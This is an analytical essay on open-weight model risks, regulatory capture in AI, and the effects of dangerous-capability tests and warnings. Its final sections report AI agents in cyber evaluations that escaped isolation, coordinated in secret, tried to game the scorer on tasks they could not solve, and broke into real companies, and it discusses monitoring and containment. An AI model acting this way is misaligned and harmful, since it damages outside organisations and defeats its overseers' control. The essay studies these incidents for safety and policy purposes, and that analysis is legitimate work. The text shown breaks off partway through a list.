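The clearest documented harm comes from image generators. Casper and colleagues report that modified open models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. In a passage they quote, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such material, explains that offenders can work offline on their own machines, where nobody can moderate or detect what they do. Here the extra risk comes directly from openness, and defenders gain nothing comparable. These image generators are far from the frontier of general ability, so the guidance by Tse and colleagues, which covers only general-purpose models near the frontier, would not apply to most of them.

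There is less evidence of serious hacking with open models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malicious software that used an open Alibaba model to write its commands, and linked it, with moderate confidence, to Russian state hackers. Any competent programmer could have written the commands, so the model probably added little. Researchers have also found open models adapted specifically for malicious tasks. Also in July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that there had not yet been widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety.

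Misuse of a closed model is much easier to discover than misuse of an open one. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. The company noticed because the hackers were using its service, and it banned their accounts. Had they used an open model on their own computers, perhaps nobody would have known that AI was involved. Counting known incidents therefore makes open models look safer than closed ones, even if people misuse both equally often.

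### Small steps that add up

OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly by showing that it added little to what other open models could do. This is a reasonable argument for one release, since withholding a model achieves nothing if people can download an equally dangerous one. But once developers publish a slightly better model, it becomes the baseline for the next. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call this a moving target in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* They write that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests.

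The scores on Epoch AI's index show how far small steps can go in a year.

| Open model | Released | Score | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (updated version) | May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2–148.2 |
| Qwen3-235B (updated version) | July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3–153.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 143.3–152.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1–154.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | early April 2026 | 149.9 | 147.6–157.1 |
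| Kimi K2.6 | late April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

Each score falls within the range of uncertainty for the model before it, so each developer could have said that its model was no clear advance on what was already available. But the last score is 9.4 points above the first, which is more than the average gap of 8 points between open and closed models, and the ranges for the first and last models don't overlap. The index measures general ability, not danger, but small gains in any dangerous skill can add up in the same way. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that developers should also consider absolute risk, in case a series of releases gradually reaches a dangerous level.

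This objection applies less to the framework by Kapoor and colleagues than to the way developers use it, because the framework's second step is to estimate how large the risk would be without open models, not to compare it with last month's risk. Developers could also agree on a fixed level of dangerous ability at which they stop publishing weights. Tse and colleagues propose setting this level lower for open models than for closed ones, and adjusting it to how well society can defend itself. But they give no numbers, so two developers could reach different decisions about the same model.

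### Three ways to make release safer

The simplest precaution is to release a model in stages. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled conditions, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety tests. Z.ai helped write the guidance that presents this as a good example. Each stage gives defenders time to use the model to find flaws before attackers have it, and the developer can still decide not to publish the weights.

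Suppose that publishing a model would do 3 units of good if defenders kept up with attackers and 9 units of harm if they didn't. Immediate release is then worthwhile only if defenders are more than 75 per cent likely to keep up. If testing in stages would catch two thirds of the harmful cases before the weights came out, the expected harm if defenders fell behind would drop to 3 units and the threshold to 50 per cent. But this works only if the developer is willing to withhold the weights when testing finds a problem. Once it has published them, it has no more control than if it had released them on the first day. Losing control matters because a model can create attacks, as GLM-5.3 did using Firefox's repairs.

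A more lasting approach is to remove dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it. Casper describes an experiment in which researchers removed much of the text related to biological hazards. The resulting model was about ten times as resistant to later attempts to teach it this material as models protected by earlier methods applied after training. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training, according to Casper and colleagues, but it also removed many harmless documents.

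OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology sources. The model still did as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced. The remaining text may have been enough to learn from. Even after thorough filtering, a user can give the model the missing information in a document or let it search the web. Filtering could still make open models safer in biology, where defence is hardest, but it is much less promising against hacking, because the knowledge needed to attack a program is largely the knowledge needed to protect it.

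The third approach is tamper resistance, which means training a finished model so that its safeguards are hard to remove. Casper, who works on such methods, says they have worked badly so far. The best usually withstand a few dozen steps of hostile training, or a couple of hundred at most, which takes little effort for anyone able to train a model. Some methods appear to erase dangerous knowledge but only hide it. Until these methods improve, a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights should assume that every safeguard added after training will be gone within days.

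### Does one developer's restraint matter?

Withholding a model delays its dangers only until another developer releases one as good. OpenAI would have achieved little by withholding gpt-oss, which scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, because Alibaba had released the stronger Qwen3 model in the table 11 days earlier. Withholding gpt-oss might have mattered more for the abilities measured by the biology tests on which it led. If the Chinese company Moonshot had withheld Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, people could still have downloaded GLM-5.1, which scored only 1.7 points lower on Epoch's index.

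If a frontier company such as Anthropic or OpenAI published its best model, however, everyone would have the model's hacking skills perhaps four to seven months sooner, and defenders would lose the time in which they can use such models while attackers mostly can't. Rivals could also study the weights and build on them. The misuse claim is therefore strong against publishing the most capable models immediately, but weak against publishing one that is no better than several open models already in use. Image generators are an exception, because people can do serious harm with even a modest one.

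Keeping the best models closed also has a drawback, because it leaves more power with the few companies that own them. A delay of several months is a compromise because defenders get to use each advance first, and everyone else gets it before the owners' advantage becomes permanent. At present that delay exists mainly because open developers are behind, not because anyone has decided how long it should be. If open developers caught up, there would be no delay unless they chose to wait.

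Open developers have little reason to delay a release alone, since whoever publishes first wins the users. Most of the leading ones are Chinese, so an American rule would not bind them. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk don't yet cover open models. A common limit would have to include the Chinese companies. It should also apply only to models that are near the frontier or built for a plainly harmful use, or it would burden thousands of small developers whose models add no serious risk.

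## Does safety regulation entrench the largest companies?

Voluntary promises bind only the companies that make them, and those companies can withdraw them. Many people who worry about AI therefore want laws that require every developer of dangerous systems to test them, publish a safety plan and report accidents. Critics object that large companies can easily afford to comply and their smaller competitors can't. An essay from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, calls the result "guardrails that double as moats", meaning safety rules that also protect large companies from competition.

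Regulation works as intended if it covers the companies whose systems are dangerous, and if the people who write and enforce it serve the public. It could entrench the largest companies in two ways. A rule that costs every company about the same is a bigger burden on small ones, even if large companies had no part in writing it. Large companies may also shape the rules to serve their own interests, which is called regulatory capture. Exempting small companies reduces the cost problem but doesn't prevent capture.

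### Fixed costs and small companies

Suppose that complying with a safety law costs every developer $2 million a year, an invented figure. That is 10 per cent of revenue for a start-up with sales of $20 million, but 0.01 per cent for a company with sales of $20 billion. The table shows the effect of exempting companies with revenue below $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, with exemption |
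|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 10% | 0 |
| $200 million | 1% | 0 |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $20 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

With the exemption, the law costs the most relative to revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million, and 0.4 per cent of revenue is unlikely to drive it out of business. The example also exaggerates the advantage of size, because a company with more models has more to test.

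### What Europe's privacy law did

Economists have measured effects of this kind from privacy regulation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits what companies may do with personal data. It applies to companies anywhere that handle the data of people in the EU, and fines can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that about a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and that the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2 per cent. The fall in new apps matters more, because most apps that left probably had few users. Developers can't easily predict which apps will succeed, and the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations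 fell nearly as much as the total. Janßen and colleagues used a model of the market to estimate that the law would eventually reduce the value consumers get from apps by 32 per cent, not counting any benefit to their privacy.

They also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These answers suggest the law was at least partly responsible, although the survey could not include developers who had already left the business.

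Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had caused most of the disappearances itself. It had begun removing outdated apps for the first time in its store's ten-year history, and the total fell by more than 116,000 in one day, over a month before the law took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and the number in its store hardly changed that spring. This is a strong objection to the figure for apps that disappeared, but a weaker one to the figure for new apps, because Janßen and colleagues found that these fell by about half in Apple's store as well. But Apple had also started rejecting apps built from commercial templates in 2017, and neither store had a large group of apps that the law clearly didn't affect to compare with the rest. The law probably reduced the number of new apps, but it is uncertain by how much.

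Fewer apps do not necessarily mean that the largest companies gained. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tested more directly whether they did in *Privacy & market concentration* (2022). Websites hire outside vendors to sell their advertising space, count their visitors or host their videos. The economists visited more than 27,000 popular websites repeatedly during 2018, appearing each time as a user in France, and recorded which vendors each site used.

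*Privacy and Market Concentration*, a study later published in *Management Science*, found that websites were using 15 per cent fewer vendors one week after the law took effect. They were more likely to keep the big ones, so market concentration, the degree to which a few companies dominate, rose by 17 per cent. Google and Facebook gained the most. By the end of the year both figures had returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising, where concentration was still 6.3 per cent higher.

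The recovery doesn't show that the harm was temporary. The industry had been growing for years, so vendor use might have risen further without the law. European regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have gone back to their old vendors when they saw no fines. With strict enforcement, the increase in concentration might have lasted.

Johnson and colleagues also point to a cause besides compliance costs. Websites may have preferred well-known suppliers because using one seemed less likely to lead to legal trouble. Exempting small suppliers from paperwork would not have changed that preference.

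### What carries over to AI

Two people can write an app in a few months. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and only five to ten American companies do it. The hypothetical $2 million is only 0.2 per cent of a $1 billion training run. An economist interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) said the worry about barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" to training runs on that scale.

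The evidence about apps applies much better to the thousands of companies that use someone else's model to build products, such as programs that sort job applications or summarise medical notes. Their costs are low, nobody can predict which will succeed, and they might abandon a product because of a legal bill that OpenAI could easily pay. A law that regulates how companies use AI is therefore more likely to entrench large companies than one that regulates how they build the most powerful models.

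Safety regulation may also favor large companies by changing which vendors buyers choose. A hospital or bank that is legally responsible for the AI it uses will prefer a supplier that has been audited and has a large legal department. If a safety law made buyers more cautious, Anthropic and Google could gain customers even from rivals that the law exempted.

### Who the AI laws cover

Most American laws aimed at frontier AI exempt small developers from their heaviest duties. The thresholds for frontier models are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Laws about the use of AI usually cover many more companies.

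| Law | Who must comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Report serious safety incidents; the larger companies must also publish a safety framework |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Mainly developers above the same two thresholds | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours |
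| Illinois, employment law of 2024 | Nearly every employer in the state that uses AI in decisions such as hiring | Tell workers about it and avoid discriminatory effects |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, unless they can show that the model poses no systemic risk | Test for serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft |
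| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Companies of any size that supply AI for purposes such as hiring or lending, with some relief for small ones | Manage risks, keep records and show that the system meets the rules |

A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, estimated the cost of the quality management system that the EU requires for high-risk uses of AI. A company would spend between €193,000 and €330,000 to set one up from scratch, and then about €71,000 a year to maintain it. For a company with annual sales of €2 million, the higher setup cost is 16.5 per cent of a year's revenue. Companies that already have such a system, as makers of medical devices do, would pay much less. The study predates the final law, so its figures are only a rough guide.

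The frontier laws impose a much lighter burden relative to revenue. Even if complying with California's SB 53 took 20 people at a cost of $500,000 each, the $10 million total would be 2 per cent of revenue for a company at the law's threshold and 0.05 per cent for one with revenue of $20 billion. Companies also do much of this work already. The law requires large developers to publish the kind of safety policy that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published voluntarily by 2024.

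A threshold that exempts small companies today may cover them later. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe how critics raised this objection to an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, because the cost of that much compute would fall. If computing kept getting cheaper at the rate it did between 2006 and 2021, a training run that costs $100 million now would cost about $6 million in ten years. In response, the bill's supporters limited it to models that also cost at least $100 million to train.

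Compute thresholds also miss some capable models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold. They would regulate companies instead of models, for example companies that spend more than a certain amount a year on AI research or compute.

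Spending seems a better basis than revenue for deciding which companies face the heaviest duties. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist co-founded, raised billions of dollars before it had anything to sell. A revenue threshold would exempt such a company even if it trained the world's most powerful model, while a spending threshold would cover it without affecting a start-up that fine-tunes an open model. Neither would cover a small company that found a cheap way to build something dangerous, so a regulator would still need the power to impose these duties on companies below the threshold.

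### What large companies support and oppose

Accusations of regulatory capture became common in May 2023, when Sam Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. If companies need a licence to compete, those that already have one have an advantage. But in the same month OpenAI wrote that less capable models should be exempt from such rules. That autumn Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* pointed out that challengers were also asking governments to intervene, so support for a rule doesn't show that it protects the largest companies.

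A longer analysis from the R Street Institute uses Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" to explain how capture can occur without dishonesty. In the American South, Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers profited from them. In AI, safety advocates would be the Baptists and the leading developers the bootleggers. The analysis argues that strong competition gives developers a commercial motive to support regulation, but it doesn't show that any of them has acted on it. As evidence of competition, it notes that five or six companies have taken turns in the lead and that prices for models of the same quality have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023.

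The largest AI companies' response to California's SB 1047 fits poorly with the theory that they want costly rules to keep rivals out. The bill would have made developers legally responsible for taking reasonable care to prevent disasters, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it set strict standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings.

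Two years later Newsom signed two laws that OpenAI did support. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system in which California approves independent organisations to check AI systems. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law to register from 2029. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, opposed both because they could add to a patchwork of rules, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

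These laws demand little of developers, because they regulate auditors and don't require any AI company to hire one, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. But an audit can reduce a company's legal liability for harm, which gives an advantage to companies that can afford one. AB 1405 may also favour large auditing firms, because every auditor must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years and can't assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the audited company within the past year. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying that the industry can't be expected to "grade its own homework". The rules for auditors protect their independence, so they are probably worth the extra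 cost.

On the day of the signing, OpenAI also urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national safety rules. A single national law could help small developers, because complying with ten different state laws may cost nearly ten times as much as complying with one. Capability-based rules would at first affect only the frontier companies. But open models have been matching frontier models' general ability within months, so a fixed capability threshold would soon cover smaller developers too. Covering them might be right if the capability is dangerous at any company, but it would raise costs for OpenAI's competitors.

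Twenty days later OpenAI signed the White House accord, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce the companies' promise of outside audits. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the executives as endorsing a federal approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight.

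The accord doesn't keep competitors out, since no company has to sign it. It could become a barrier if government departments bought AI only from companies that had. The more immediate danger is that Congress treats it as a substitute for the mandatory rules OpenAI had requested. The R Street Institute prefers such private arrangements because it thinks they are harder to capture, and cites credit-rating agencies as a model. But before the 2008 financial crisis, those agencies gave top ratings to thousands of bad mortgage securities and were paid by the banks that issued them. If AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors will have the same reason to be lenient.

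### When companies weaken the rules

Companies usually gain more from a weak law than from a costly one that also burdens their rivals. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 to find out which kind of capture experts worried about. The interviewees came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and none then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The study counts industry influence as capture only if it produces a policy that harms the public interest, so successful lobbying for a good law doesn't count.

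Most of the experts feared that the industry would get weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to gain an advantage over competitors, and one of them doubted that companies were trying to do this, because they had not yet made AI commercially successful. The leading companies now earn billions of dollars a year, so that reason no longer holds. Another expert thought that a large company might want the law to require what it already did, which would cost it nothing and force its rivals to catch up. SB 53 fits that description, but safety laws are also meant to force careless companies to catch up.

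In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Some saw Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an example, since regulators might adopt a company's policy as their starting point. Thirteen interviews covered direct lobbying, and ten covered the industry's influence on universities, which depend on it for money and computing power. In 2023, companies and other industry organisations hired 85 per cent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI. Still, most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. The interviews were few and took place before most of the laws in the table existed, so they are evidence of what informed people feared but don't establish how often those fears have come true.

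Wei and colleagues write that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. In 2023, when Altman was calling for licences, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to soften its AI Act, arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Mistral, a small French start-up, lobbied for an exemption from the same law with the help of Cédric O, a former minister and one of its co-founders. Weaker rules can therefore help challengers as well as the largest companies.

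Companies can also use safety research to argue against oversight. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how they use privacy techniques, evaluations and alignment methods to influence the law. A company that shows policymakers impressive safety tests may persuade them that they don't need tests of their own. The company's tests may be good, but if nobody outside the company can check them, policymakers have to trust its account.

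Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (*AI & Society*, 2025) argues that AI safety rules are especially vulnerable to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites his reasons: AI changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Regulators who need expert advice therefore have to ask the companies they regulate. These conditions make both kinds of capture easier, so they don't help predict whether the rules will end up too strict for small companies or too weak for everyone.

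Groups outside the AI industry also have an interest in the rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies could use a central regulator to protect themselves from AI. For example, a rule that only licensed lawyers may sell legal advice written by AI would hurt OpenAI as well as its smaller rivals.

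A delay can help companies as much as a weaker law. In July 2026 the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *The National Law Review*. The industry had pressed for simpler rules, but the technical standards that companies needed were also late, and small companies gained time too. The delay shows that the industry can get what it wants, but it doesn't prove that lobbying was the reason.

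A weak law usually fails without backfiring, because it leaves people about as safe as before. But it does harm if it replaces a stronger law. Suppose that state laws lower the chance of a serious AI accident by 2 percentage points. A national law that replaced them would lower it by 5 points if Congress passed it intact, but by only half a point if companies weakened it first. Replacing the state laws would then gain 3 points or lose 1.5, so by the break-even rule Congress should do it only if the strong version is more than a third likely. If the national law set a minimum and let states go further, a weak version would not cause this loss. Large companies have usually wanted national rules to replace state ones, and safety advocates have good reason to resist the replacement.

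### When fewer companies would mean less safety

Even if regulation entrenches the largest companies, that may not make AI more dangerous. In Gan's model, companies race less hard when there are fewer of them. Fewer companies are also easier to watch. A regulator with 60 inspectors could put 12 in each of five companies, but only three in each of twenty. People may be right to object that entrenchment raises prices or concentrates political power, but those harms are separate from AI safety.

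Supervision becomes harder, however, when the regulator depends on the companies it supervises. The United States has only one maker of large airliners, Boeing, and the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Although regulators had very few companies to watch, they relied on Boeing to tell them what mattered, and they did not fully understand a new flight-control system that contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people.

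Very large companies are also hard to punish. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, notes that many technology companies have become very large relative to the penalties that enforcement agencies can impose. Eric Holder, then US Attorney General, told the Senate in 2013 that some banks had grown so large that prosecuting them could damage the economy. A government that relied on one company's AI for defence or tax collection might be just as reluctant to order that company to switch off a dangerous model.

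Entrenchment would also reduce safety if the excluded companies were more careful than those that remained, or made the tools for checking the remaining companies' models. A start-up that tests other companies' models can find problems that the developers missed or preferred not to report. A law that made such a start-up meet the same requirements as OpenAI would remove one of the companies best placed to catch OpenAI's mistakes. Registration for auditors should therefore be cheap, even if the rules on their independence are strict.

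The number of companies regulators can safely supervise depends mostly on how much regulators can learn without relying on those companies. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government, non-industry funding for outside researchers, and more openness about lobbying. In September 2026 Newsom ordered California officials to put the new auditing laws into effect sooner and raised the possibility of placing approved auditors inside frontier companies. If the state paid those auditors and saw their findings before the companies did, it would no longer have to rely on a company's own account of its models.

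## Do public warnings and tests of dangerous abilities cause harm?

An auditor inside an AI company has to find out what a model can do. The most direct way is to have it attempt something dangerous where it can't hurt anyone. Developers and government institutes already test whether models can break into computers or deceive their supervisors. People who worry about AI warn the public using these results and their own arguments.

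Critics think both practices cause harm. In 2026 several models broke into real companies' systems during tests. Warnings may attract investors to AI, or lose credibility when the feared events don't happen. If warnings end up in training data, models could also learn from them how a dangerous AI behaves.

Testing works as intended if the model stays confined to the test environment, and warnings do if the people who hear them become more careful and stay careful until the danger arrives.

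### Tests that reached real companies

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses, with the usual safeguards switched off to see their full ability. The models, working as agents, got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into an application run by a customer of Modal, another AI cloud company. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that other developers rely on.

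Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity three days later and disclosed its role on 21 July. It could have acted much sooner, because some of its staff had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June an alert led staff to one of the tests, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

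Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, because many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. Some had read the published description of the test and wrongly concluded that the right answer wouldn't be enough to pass. They kept attacking for days after they had an answer that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted.

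METR took no payment for this work, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and could remove confidential details, but METR states that the report notes every important removal. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so the account of the missed signs comes only from OpenAI.

OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The company estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests its stronger models with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should stop the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

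OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three organisations since April. One organisation lost credentials and had several hundred rows of data exposed. In another incident, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

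Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that ran the tests, left the connection open. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first evidence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has since added a program that blocks a model's attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that by September the company had searched 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner.

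Irregular was also testing Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 when that model broke into another company. The model changed the company's internal systems, a person told Mann (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). Irregular told NPR (2026) that it was the same kind of incident as Anthropic's, but Meta would not give further details of what its model did.

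### Was testing to blame?

Poor isolation explains most of what happened at Anthropic and Meta. Only six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review, or about one in 23,500, broke into a real organisation's systems. Checking for an internet connection beforehand would probably have prevented all six.

OpenAI's case is harder to explain this way, because its agents broke out of an environment that the company thought it had sealed. The agents had started sending one another messages during training in May, two months before the attack, so cancelling the July tests would not have removed the underlying behaviour. But the tests made that behaviour more dangerous. They included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages came from that group. The missing safeguards mattered even more. When OpenAI later repeated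 the test with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100.

This is a real drawback of testing, because a developer has to turn those safeguards off to learn the worst a model can do. If developers don't run these tests, they leave attackers to find out first.

Anthropic's tests caused the break-ins that the victims had missed, so discovering them does not count as a benefit of testing. But the tests did reveal how the models behave when a target turns out to be real, which nobody had set out to measure. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself that it was not. A newer research model stopped. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison, since each model faced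 a different situation. Even so, a developer would want to know about this behaviour before customers give these models access to their own systems.

The case against testing is therefore strong when tests are poorly isolated, but it does not justify stopping them. Developers can improve isolation, monitor every run and give models a way to report that a task is impossible. A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) calls for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose incidents. These measures would help most if someone were also required to act on early warning signs, such as those OpenAI had for weeks.

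### Do warnings advertise AI?

People who hear that a technology could overthrow governments also learn that it is powerful. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release. Five months later Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company.

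The publicity may have helped, but Microsoft also wanted a large customer for its cloud computing and a way to catch up with Google. The warning also did not keep the technology scarce. That August, two graduate students published their own version of the model, trained with about $50,000 of computing time. OpenAI released the full model in November.

The best-known warning came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it. No leading company paused, and one signatory, Elon Musk, was setting up xAI at the time. Critics, including the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, complained that the letter spread hype about AI's power. Private investment in generative AI, which produces text and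 images, rose about eightfold that year to $25 billion, by Stanford University's count. The letter probably added very little to that rise, since investors could try ChatGPT for themselves and Microsoft had announced another multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI two months before the letter.

Warnings had more influence when few investors had heard of powerful AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky has spent most of his career warning that AI could kill everyone. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first big investors, through a 2010 conference organised by an institute Yudkowsky had co-founded. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up artificial general intelligence, by interesting people in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but the facts about DeepMind support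 him.

A warning's effect on governments depends on its content. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay in which he argued that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and that the United States had to build it before China. A government that believed him had a reason to race. A warning that nobody knows how to control such a system gives a government less reason to hurry, because winning the race would then be dangerous too. People who want to slow AI down should therefore talk more about loss of control than about military advantage.

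A company can also advertise its product by admitting what the product did. NPR noted that Meta disclosed its model's break-in on the same day Mark Zuckerberg announced a preview of a new coding tool. But the break-in was also embarrassing, and Meta's reluctance to discuss it suggests the company didn't see it as good publicity.

### What false alarms cost

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. People who had mocked the original warning felt vindicated, and many still cite GPT-2 when a company calls a new model dangerous. In August 2025, after GPT-5 had disappointed many users, White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than a year later.

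False alarms are hard to avoid when a disaster would do great harm. Suppose that acting on a true warning prevents 19 units of harm, and acting on a false one causes 1. On average, acting then prevents more harm than it causes whenever the danger is more than 5 per cent likely, so people should act, even though warnings given at that level will be wrong about 19 times in 20. But if each false alarm makes people a tenth less likely to act on the next warning, then after seven of them people are only 48 per cent as likely to act as at first. Someone deciding whether to give a warning should also consider how a false alarm would weaken the response to later warnings.

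The evidence that people lose trust this way is mixed even for tornadoes, where about three quarters of American warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed more people in areas with more false alarms. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found that those in counties with more false alarms were no less likely to say they would take shelter.

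Polls on AI show no sign that the public has stopped listening. The Pew Research Center found that 38 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2022. The figure rose to 52 per cent in 2023 and was still 50 per cent in 2025, after two years without the kind of disaster the pause letter's signatories feared. But these polls measure worry about AI, including worry about jobs and fake videos, rather than trust in the people who gave the warnings. The loss of trust may matter more among officials like Sacks, who have the power to act.

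The wording of a warning affects how much credibility it can lose. A forecast that AI will cause a disaster by a certain year is proved wrong if the year passes without one. It is less risky to warn that developers can't yet reliably control their agents, because that warning sets no date and anyone can check it against the tests. OpenAI warned in 2019 that its model could be misused, but news outlets ran headlines saying the model was dangerous.

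Safeguards can raise false alarms too. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' filters blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an open model instead.

### Do models learn misbehaviour from warnings?

The third charge is that models learn to misbehave by reading about AI systems that misbehave. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, changing only what each version read about AI:

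- The first read ordinary web text.
- The second read the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI, along with hostile portrayals of other intelligent beings.
- The third read ordinary text plus millions of invented documents in which AI systems misbehave, which made up about 1 per cent of its training data.
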